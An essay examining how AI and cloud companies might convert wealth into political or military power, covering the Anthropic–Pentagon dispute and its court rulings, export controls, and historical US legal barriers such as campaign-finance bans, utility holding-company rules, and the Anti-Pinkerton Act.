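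Suppliers may also help decide what an army buys next. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set up Project Meridian to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel broke rules on open meetings and balanced membership, and in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel can only advise, and the non-profit running it says that taking part gives no advantage in winning contracts.

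### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services involved. Microsoft's other Israeli contracts continued, including cybersecurity work.

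This is a rare case of a hyperscaler using its control of compute against a military customer, but it had little military effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, and an Israeli official said operations had not suffered. Israel could take its data elsewhere, so it did not need to compel Microsoft.

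Microsoft could enforce its rule only after it learned what the customer was doing, and its investigation began with information from journalists. It said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the stored material, out of respect for customers' privacy. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy may not know when an army is breaking its terms. It could inspect everything, but that would give it a different kind of power over the army.

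### A company with an army

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later charters let it build forts, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers, partly because London was months away by sea. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after making a secret deal with one of the ruler's generals. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces.

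The East India Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indian. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares the power of today's technology giants with the Company's in this period, but accepts that they may lack its economic and military strength. None of them has territory to tax or soldiers to collect the taxes. A leading AI company that built its own weapons would resemble the Company more closely.

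Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company's army under the Crown. The process began when the Company ran short of money in 1772. The Regulating Act of 1773 required directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and war in India, in return for a loan of £1.4 million. A stronger bill in 1783 would have transferred control to commissioners chosen by Parliament, but the Company campaigned against it and George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 put a board of ministers over the Company's political and military decisions but let the Company keep control of its trade and most of its appointments.

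Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India and the Company's army to the Crown. Parliament could impose conditions because the Company needed its charter renewed about every twenty years and sometimes needed public money. A data-centre owner has no charter to renew, though it may need new permits and public support.

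The Company's long survival also shows that political influence can protect military power, because the Company's influence helped defeat the bill that would have ended its control soonest. Parliament then took control by supervising the force directly. Indians, who had not chosen the Company, could not vote for the Parliament that replaced it.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over terms of use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District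 Court for the Northern District of California, recounts this history and what followed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that all its AI contracts allow any lawful use.

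Another disagreement arose after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the California court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

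On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out.

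About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this threatened the company's access to compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also rent Anthropic the machines it runs on. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and dealt with defence procurement.

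The armed forces kept using Claude at first. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated its maker a risk.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. One law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation of technology by "any person". The difference in wording helps explain why one court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

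In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and gave final judgment against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no fair chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she also refused the government's request for a short delay. Lin found, and the government no longer disputed, that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and could not see what the military asked Claude.

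In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court said it was weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

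Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and that the 2018 law covers this even if the company's motives are good. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a weapon or other critical system would not work as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

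The disagreement is partly about when a company can exercise control. Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use. The appeals court was also concerned with choices made during training, which can shape how a model responds even if the company cannot access the military network it runs on.

The 2018 designation remains in force. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision two days later, when Morse predicted that it would probably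 agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

### A veto, a refusal or a punishment

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The democratic case for his view is that when a company's contract forbids something the law permits, its managers have made a rule of war that voters cannot change. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

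Michael went further on television in November. He said that Anthropic barred battlefield management and weapons development, which would make it useless to much of the defence industry, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, reporting on the ruling that Michael welcomed, says instead that the company allowed weapons development but barred lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's veto was therefore probably narrower than he suggested.

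Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon was also weak, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing it would take some work. But Amodei had offered to help with the transition, and Anthropic did not cut off anyone's access during it.

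Anthropic's defenders can describe the same conduct as an ordinary refusal to sell. Its terms for the military had included the limits from the start, so it did not impose them after the military had come to depend on it. Amodei justified both limits by saying the product was unsafe for those uses, as a manufacturer may do. He also appealed to the company's values, as a printer might when turning down a pamphlet. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, which left each side free to walk away.

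The comparison to a printer is imperfect because Anthropic wanted to keep the customer. It was negotiating to put Claude on a new platform for the whole department, where its terms would have affected many more people. And the managers of a very large company made these decisions, which is not quite the same as a citizen following her conscience. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

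The argument that the government was punishing Anthropic rests on what it did after the company refused. A customer who dislikes a contract can buy elsewhere, but Hegseth also told other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. He had threatened to treat the company as either essential to national security or a danger to it, whichever would get him what he wanted. On the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

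Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before giving its reasons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that any administration could use the ruling to punish a company that fell out of favour. The court answered that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. That is a reasonable defence of removing Claude from military systems, but it does not justify barring contractors from any dealings with the company, a ban that Lin ruled unlawful.

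Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations looks most like a refusal to sell on the buyer's terms, while Hegseth's order to contractors looks like punishment. The dispute would have come much closer to a private veto if every capable developer had insisted on the same limits. Anthropic survived and sold shares to the public in November, which gives some support to the idea that private wealth can restrain a government. But a court order also protected Anthropic, and a small contractor facing the same threat might have given in before it reached a judge.

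### When governments take control of compute

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private production by requiring companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it against Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether the act could force the company to drop its limits.

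The answer might depend on how those limits work, because the act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. If the limits were only clauses in a contract, as Lin found, the government could ask for the same model without the clauses. If Anthropic had trained the relevant refusals into Claude, as the appeals court believed, the government might have to order a new model, which is closer to directing a company's research than to getting priority over its other customers.

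Computing time is easier to commandeer because it is already a standard product. The government could order a hyperscaler to give it priority on existing machines, and developers that rent their compute might lose capacity they had planned to use. Owning its data centres would not protect a company, since the act can apply to it directly.

Priority orders do not let the president take over a company. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. But governments can control private systems without owning them. Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the US government intervened when Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos, its most advanced cybersecurity model, in spring 2026. A later executive order gave the government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30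 days before their release.

The US government has a strong reason to direct private AI because it has built little AI itself. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. He wants the government to build good relations with the companies and warns that overstepping could slow innovation and make foreign customers distrust American technology.

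China has tied its companies and armed forces together more systematically through military-civil fusion, a policy that moves technologies such as AI from civilian companies to the military. Segal notes that the companies' interests do not always match the state's, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. The party's control largely prevents a company from acting like Anthropic and removes a possible check on how the military uses AI.

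### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman explained how dependence gives one country power over another. Two countries may both gain from trade, but losing it can hurt one far more than the other, especially if that country cannot quickly find another partner. The less dependent country can then influence the other without making a threat.

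Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. Germany bought the region's farm products on attractive terms, and the sellers came to rely on it. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade, so Germany could find another trading partner far more easily than Bulgaria could.

Hirschman also devised an early form of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which he used to measure how far a country relied on a few trading partners. Suppose a foreign ministry divides its cloud spending equally among Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its spending scores about 3,333 on the modern index when counted by company, but the maximum of 10,000 when counted by country, because all three companies are American. Dividing the spending protects the ministry against a decision by any one of the companies, but not against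 a decision by the United States.

*Silicon Borders* applies this concern to AI infrastructure, using the term for American restrictions on chips, models and access to online services. A government cannot easily recall exported chips, but customers can immediately lose access to a model they use over the internet. Companies may also refuse more customers than the law requires, as a precaution.

The essay predicts that large AI models will tend towards a natural monopoly because they are expensive to develop but cost little to provide to each additional user. Competition among several leading developers in late 2026 casts doubt on this, as does the large number of chips needed to serve a billion users. But the United States has leverage even without a monopoly, because most of the main suppliers operate under American law.

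Walzer's theory is of limited use here because it assumes a single political community, whose members share an understanding of their goods and can make laws together. It can explain why an American company should not buy power over the American government. It offers much less guidance on who should have decided on Starlink coverage near Crimea. Ukrainians could not vote out Musk or the American officials who might have overruled him. Walzer does value each community's right to govern itself, but that principle does not determine which of its companies' services a powerful state has to share.

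The Cairo Review cites other philosophers whose arguments apply across borders. Aaron James holds that trade should give every participant a fair share of the gains, which restrictions on AI could deny to poorer countries. Laura Valentini's work suggests that people subject to coercive economic rules are owed a justification for them. Charles Beitz argues that countries whose economies depend on one another have duties of justice over essential resources, and AI infrastructure may be becoming such a resource.

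Supporters of the restrictions reply that the same systems can help an enemy plan attacks or design weapons. This is a strong reason to withhold some capabilities from a hostile army, but a much weaker one for using the restrictions to threaten a friendly country's hospitals or ministries in a trade dispute. The essay accepts that unrestricted access would be a mistake, but warns that a government with broad powers over AI exports could use those powers for economic coercion or to protect its own industry.

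### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor enough compute to support one. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. He warns that companies could cut a weaker country off from models or compute during a dispute over tax or content rules. That would let them use a commercial advantage to pressure a foreign government that may have no legal power over their data centres.

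Leicht is more worried about Washington's control. Anthropic first released Mythos to selected users, none of which were foreign companies or governments. The Trump administration later used export-control powers in a dispute over cybersecurity, which effectively cut off foreign access to another model, Claude Fable 5. By late May a few American companies had a two-month head start in using the most capable AI.

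The danger of losing access to the newest models varies greatly with the use. Being two months behind can matter in a conflict, because a country defending its networks may need models as good as the attacker's. Early media reports suggested that America's National Security Agency was already using Mythos for offensive operations. For translating documents or managing supplies, a model that is a few months old may work almost as well. Downloadable models give other countries a fallback for such tasks if they have the chips to run them.

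Leicht thinks most medium-sized countries would fail if they tried to build their own frontier AI, because they lack the money and talent and would protect weak domestic products. He wants them to make themselves useful instead. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, South Korea has advanced memory and Taiwan has chip factories. By Hirschman's reasoning, these strengths help protect them because cutting off one of these countries would also hurt the United States. The protection lasts only while their products are hard to replace.

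A country without such an industry could offer land, electricity and money for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models run there. Leicht argues that Washington would be reluctant to break the agreement because it would lose working compute. The host could also threaten to seize the site. But AI chips lose value quickly, so the host's leverage would shrink each year unless new chips kept arriving, and either the owner or the United States could stop the supply. The owner could also withdraw its models.

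## How earlier legal barriers between wealth and power have held

American legislatures have tried for more than a century to stop companies from turning wealth into political or military power. Some laws forbid payments, such as gifts to candidates. Others restrict what a company may own or which businesses it may combine. Several of these laws applied to owners of infrastructure that everyone else needed, which makes them the closest precedents for a legal barrier between compute and power.

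### Corporate money in elections

In 1905 a New York inquiry revealed that life insurers had given policyholders' money to Theodore Roosevelt's presidential campaign. Congress responded with the Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns. The act set penalties but created no agency to look for violations, and executives could give in their own names and be repaid through bonuses. Watergate investigators later found that American Airlines, Gulf Oil and other large companies had given money illegally to Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign.

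Congress had widened the ban in 1947 to cover a corporation's own spending on elections, and in 1974 it created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to enforce the campaign laws. Two years later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates, because a large gift may buy a favour, but struck down limits on what people spend on their own political messages. It also held that the government may not restrict some speakers to give others a more equal voice. Rawls's argument for fair value therefore can't justify a spending limit in an American court.

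Two rulings in 2010 ended most of what remained of the ban on spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they did not coordinate with a candidate. A federal appeals court then reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently. That decision led to super PACs. Outside spending on the 2024 federal elections passed $4 billion, almost 12 times the 2008 figure, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026). A corporation still may not give money directly to a federal candidate, but it can give any amount to a super PAC that supports that candidate.

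The Supreme Court removed another limit on 30 June 2026, when its ruling in *NRSC v. FEC* ended the federal caps on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. For national parties, the 2026 caps were $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The caps made it harder for donors to get around the limit on direct gifts by sending money through the party. According to the law firm Rock Fusco & Connelly, Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a donor could now pay up to $500,000 of a candidate's expenses through the party, compared with a direct limit of $7,000.

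The Court's reasoning matters more to compute owners than the caps do. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for an official act, or the appearance of such an exchange, and rejects "undue influence" as a reason. No new limit can therefore reach a donor who gains access and gratitude without striking a bargain. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the ruling leaves in place the limits on gifts from individuals and corporate PACs, as well as corporations' freedom to fund outside groups.

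### Montana's attempt to redefine the corporation

In the late nineteenth century, rival mine owners known as the Copper Kings dominated Montana's politics. The state banned corporate election spending in 1912. According to KTVH's *Group aims to limit corporate political spending in Montana*, the ban lasted until 2012, when the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, finding in a brief ruling that nothing distinguished the case from *Citizens United*.

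In November 2026 Montana's voters tried another approach. Initiative 194 relies on the state's authority to decide which powers a corporation has, and withholds the power to spend money on elections. It does not claim to limit a corporation's right to speak. According to Ballotpedia, a company that spends anyway would forfeit limited liability and its other charter privileges. The rule also covers out-of-state companies that do business in Montana. George Pullman lost his town through similar reasoning, when the Illinois court held that his company's charter gave it no power to own one. Bennett and colleagues cite David Ciepley's work as a philosophical basis for the initiative. Ciepley sees corporations as franchises of government rather than products of their owners' economic liberty.

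The main legal objection comes from *Citizens United*, where the majority wrote that a state may not make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. Supporters of the initiative reply that a company cannot give up a power it never had. One scholar, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, thought even the current Supreme Court would hesitate to turn corporate law into a matter of free speech. But a court could see the initiative as a reworded version of the 1912 ban, because both stop the same companies from doing the same thing.

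The initiative passed by 65% to 34%, and opponents sued on election night, before the Associated Press called the result (Mabie (2026), *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, believes it violates free speech. He will enforce it until a court rules but will not defend it (O'Neil (2026), *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*), so its sponsors have asked to defend it themselves. Hawaii passed a similar law in May, to take effect in July 2027. Two lawsuits are challenging that law, and by mid-November the judge had not ruled on either request to suspend it (Wing (2026), *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*).

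Even if the courts uphold these laws, there is an obvious way around them. Montana Public Radio's *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans' support* (2026) reports a supporter saying that anyone who wants to spend can do so through a committee whose donors are individuals. The president of the state's Chamber of Commerce expects voters to notice no difference in the advertisements. Among the largest AI donors of 2026, these laws would restrain Anthropic and Meta, which gave as companies, but would not stop Elon Musk or the Brockmans from spending their own money.

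### The ban on gifts from government contractors

Since 1940, federal law has forbidden government contractors to make political contributions. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, says the ban protects the public against the sale of contracts and companies against officials who demand money from them. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), a case brought by three individual contractors. The judges relied on the danger of corruption and the need to award government work on merit. *NRSC v. FEC* leaves the corruption argument intact but casts doubt on whether the merit argument still counts.

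The federal ban on political contributions by government contractors covers gifts to super PACs. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) treats anyone who has a federal contract, or is bidding for one, as a contractor, but it lets a contractor's shareholders, officers and employees give their own money. A contractor can also run a corporate PAC, which collects limited donations from individuals.

An AI company that sells its models directly to the Pentagon therefore can't give to a super PAC, but its president can give his own money. OpenAI president Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future were allowed whatever OpenAI sold to the government, as long as the money was his own. Anthropic's case is harder to judge. The company itself gave about $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns on policy as well as elections, and it had signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July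 2025. The ban would apply only if Anthropic itself held or sought a federal contract when it gave, and if the gift had what the law calls a political purpose.

A large company can also put its federal work in a separate subsidiary. In 2014 the FEC dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million gift to a super PAC because a subsidiary, rather than the parent, held the federal contracts. The FEC's rules require a direct contract with the government, so a developer whose models reach the army through another supplier may not count as a contractor.

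Companies that break the ban pay small fines. The FEC first enforced it over a super PAC gift in 2017, fining Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. It later fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 gift. Alpha Marine Services paid $17,000 over a $100,000 gift, although the super PAC had already returned the money, the Campaign Legal Center reports. All three fines were between 17% and 19% of the gift. A company hoping for a contract worth hundreds of millions could regard that as a small expense, though it would also risk its reputation with the officials who award contracts.

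Most violators probably escape even that. Craig Holman, a campaigner who has filed many complaints about contractors' indirect gifts, told the Washington Examiner in *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* that none had led to enforcement. Congress gave the FEC six seats, allowed neither party more than three, and required four votes for action so that neither party could use the agency against the other. But the four-vote rule also lets either party block a case, and too many vacancies can stop enforcement altogether.

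Weak enforcement also undermines the disclosure rules the Supreme Court relied on in *NRSC v. FEC*. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses two super PACs in the Leading the Future network of hiding what they spent by paying through shell companies.

Michigan's voters approved a much broader ban in November 2026, with 81% in favour. Proposal 2 covers regulated utilities and companies with more than $250,000 a year in government contracts. It also covers their presidents, board members and lobbyists, and those people's immediate families, according to FOX 17's *Consumers Energy, Mackinac Center for Public Policy file lawsuits against Proposal 2*. In state and local elections, it would close the route that Brockman used, because an executive of a company with a large enough state contract could not give either.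 But it also restricts people because of a relative's job, which is one of the objections in a lawsuit by the utility Consumers Energy.

On 2 December, in a case brought by a think tank, a federal judge suspended the measure's wider disclosure rule for 28 days. He had not ruled on the contribution ban, which was still due to take effect, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026).

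### Railways that owned coal mines

Pennsylvania's coal railways owned many of the mines along their lines. They could charge rival mines high rates or leave them short of wagons, much as a cloud company could give its own AI models priority over a customer's. In 1906 Congress forbade railways to carry goods across state lines if they had produced the goods, owned them or had any interest in them. The rule, known as the commodities clause, exempted timber and anything a railway needed for its own operations. Congress also left out oil pipelines, most of which belonged to Standard Oil.

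The clause lost much of its force within three years. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld it but ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railway an interest in the coal. A railway could also sell its coal at the mine and then carry it for the buyer. One railway, the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western, promptly helped its shareholders set up a company to buy its coal.

Government lawyers challenged such arrangements one at a time over the next decade. The Supreme Court ruled against the Lackawanna's contract in 1915, and in 1920 it ordered the break-up of the Reading group, which had put its railway and coal companies under one holding company. But in 1936 the Court allowed a railway owned by U.S. Steel to carry the steelmaker's products. By then, whether the clause applied depended less on whether an owner had two conflicting businesses than on how its lawyers had arranged them.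 Congress dropped the clause in 1995, long after trucks had taken much of the railways' traffic.

### Electricity holding companies

By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about 73% of America's privately owned electricity industry, close to the share of AI compute that five companies hold today. They controlled local utilities with little money of their own by using the pyramids of part-owned companies that Carvalho describes, sometimes many layers deep. State regulators couldn't follow payments between companies in different states. The collapse of Samuel Insull's group in 1932 ruined many small investors.

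The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required most utility holding companies to shrink to a single connected electricity system and allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility. It also banned registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from contributing to any candidate or party at any level of government. Their lobbyists had to report what they were paid and what they spent.

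Senator Hugo Black's investigators found that utilities opposing the bill had sent Congress thousands of telegrams using people's names without their knowledge. After the bill passed, the largest groups refused to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then spent about two decades breaking up the groups, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

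The breakup of the electricity holding companies was the most thorough dispersal of private infrastructure in American history, and it shows that a government can break up an industry with great political influence. Conditions were unusually favourable, since the Depression and Insull's collapse had discredited the companies. The breakup was also easier than splitting a cloud company would be, because a local electricity network can run under a new owner without much change.

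The act's exemptions mattered more as time passed. A holding company that operated mainly in one state could avoid most of the rules, and in 1992 Congress exempted many independent power producers. The SEC itself had recommended repeal in 1982, arguing that state regulators and ordinary securities law now served the same purpose. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

The repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 also ended its ban on political contributions, although the case for ending the act's limits on ownership had little to do with politics. In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted paying about $60 million to a nonprofit controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, who had helped it win a billion-dollar rescue of two nuclear plants. Prosecutors later punished the scheme as bribery. The 1935 ban would have made the investigators' job simpler, because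 they would not have had to prove what the company got in return.

### Banking and commerce

A bank owned by a manufacturer might lend to its owner on easy terms and refuse to lend to its owner's rivals. American law has limited banks to banking since the nineteenth century, but a parent company could still own a bank alongside other businesses. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 largely ended this by barring companies that control a bank from running ordinary commercial businesses. Owning 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares counts as control, and the Federal Reserve, which approves acquisitions, can find control at lower levels of ownership.

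Companies looked for gaps in the law's definitions. The 1956 act covered only owners of two or more banks, so in the late 1960s the largest banks reorganised under parents that owned just one. Congress extended the law to those parents in 1970. The revised law defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans, so companies opened institutions that did only one of these. Congress closed that gap in 1987 but let existing owners keep their institutions. It also exempted certain industrial banks, most of them in Utah, which allows the carmaker BMW to own an American bank. Walmart applied to open an industrial bank in 2005 but withdrew its application in 2007 after strong opposition.

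The related separation between ordinary banks and investment banks lasted from 1933 to 1999, but the Federal Reserve weakened it long before Congress repealed it. From 1987 it let bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from securities that the law restricted, and it raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. A regulator that can interpret a legal barrier can gradually dismantle it without asking the legislature.

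US law still separates banking from commerce, but that separation did not end the government's dependence on banks. In 2008 the federal government rescued the largest ones because it feared their failure would hurt everyone else. A rule that kept cloud companies out of other industries would likewise leave ministries dependent on those companies.

### Private armies and hired guards

In 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 armed members of a socialist workers' society through Chicago. Illinois had just forbidden private groups to drill or parade with weapons without the governor's permission, and a court fined him $10. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). Every state now restricts private military activity in some way, but prosecutions are rare. After the far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, the city and local residents sued armed groups and won court orders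 barring them from returning in force.

States were much more lenient towards companies. From the 1860s Pennsylvania gave police powers to guards whom railways, mines and ironworks chose and paid, so the same industries that lobbied legislatures could also employ armed police. These company police broke strikes until the state withdrew their authority in 1931.

In 1892 Carnegie Steel sent 300 agents of the Pinkerton detective agency to its works at Homestead, Pennsylvania, where they fought a day-long battle with strikers in which about ten people died. Congress responded in 1893 with the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which barred the federal government from employing anyone who worked for Pinkerton or a similar organisation. Companies could still hire Pinkertons under the Act, as Carnegie Steel had done.

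The Anti-Pinkerton Act is still in force but now prevents very little. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that an organisation is similar to Pinkerton only if it offers "quasi-military armed forces for hire". In 2006 the government's auditors also read the act narrowly when they rejected a challenge to contracts for armed guards in Iraq. These readings help explain how the United States could have more private contractors than troops in Afghanistan without changing the law.

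These laws might do little to stop an AI company from assembling its own armed force. Illinois's law applied to a "body of men", and many later ones also refer to groups of people who train or parade together. Three engineers with a warehouse of armed drones may not count as such a group. Weapons and aviation laws would restrict them, but a legislature that wanted to forbid private armies of machines would have to do so explicitly.

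### Which barriers lasted, and which worked

| Barrier | In force | Main leak | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate gifts to federal candidates | 1907 to now | Super PACs and personal giving | Still law |
| Corporate spending on federal elections | 1947–2010 | Corporate PACs and issue advertising | Supreme Court |
| Montana's ban on corporate spending | 1912–2012 | Personal giving | Supreme Court |
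| Gifts from federal contractors | 1940 to now | Executives, affiliates and weak enforcement | Still law |
| Railways carrying their own goods | 1906–1995 | Separate companies with the same owners | Congress |
| Electricity holding companies | 1935–2005 | Exemptions | Congress |
| Banking and commerce | 1956 to now | Narrow definitions of a bank | Still law |
| Government hiring of Pinkertons | 1893 to now | Narrow reading of "similar" | Still law |

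Bans on payments have lasted at least as long as bans on a status or structure. The ban on corporate gifts to candidates is almost 120 years old, and Montana's law was in force for 100 years, compared with 70 for the Holding Company Act. But how long a law lasts is a poor measure of its success, as the Anti-Pinkerton Act shows. The limits on electricity and banking did more than any ban on payments because they changed who controlled which assets. A company that has sold its power stations can't easily get them back, while a donor barred from giving to a candidate can find another recipient within days.

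Courts struck down bans on payments because they restricted speech, and no later legislative majority could restore them. But the Supreme Court upheld the structural laws, so the owners had to persuade Congress or a regulator instead, which took the electricity industry 70 years. Courts would probably uphold structural rules for compute too, unless a judge decided that running an AI model is a form of speech.

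A clear legal line helped only when it was based on who controlled a business rather than on the business's legal form. The commodities clause seemed simple, but the Court let railways keep their coal by holding shares in coal companies. Banking law held up better because it counts shares, lets the regulator consider other evidence of control, and has been revised by a willing Congress when companies found gaps. Dedicated regulators made a great difference in electricity and banking, but the FEC is also a dedicated regulator and does its job badly. Unlike the FEC, the SEC and the Federal Reserve could act without the consent of both political parties, and the industries they regulated needed their approval to do business.

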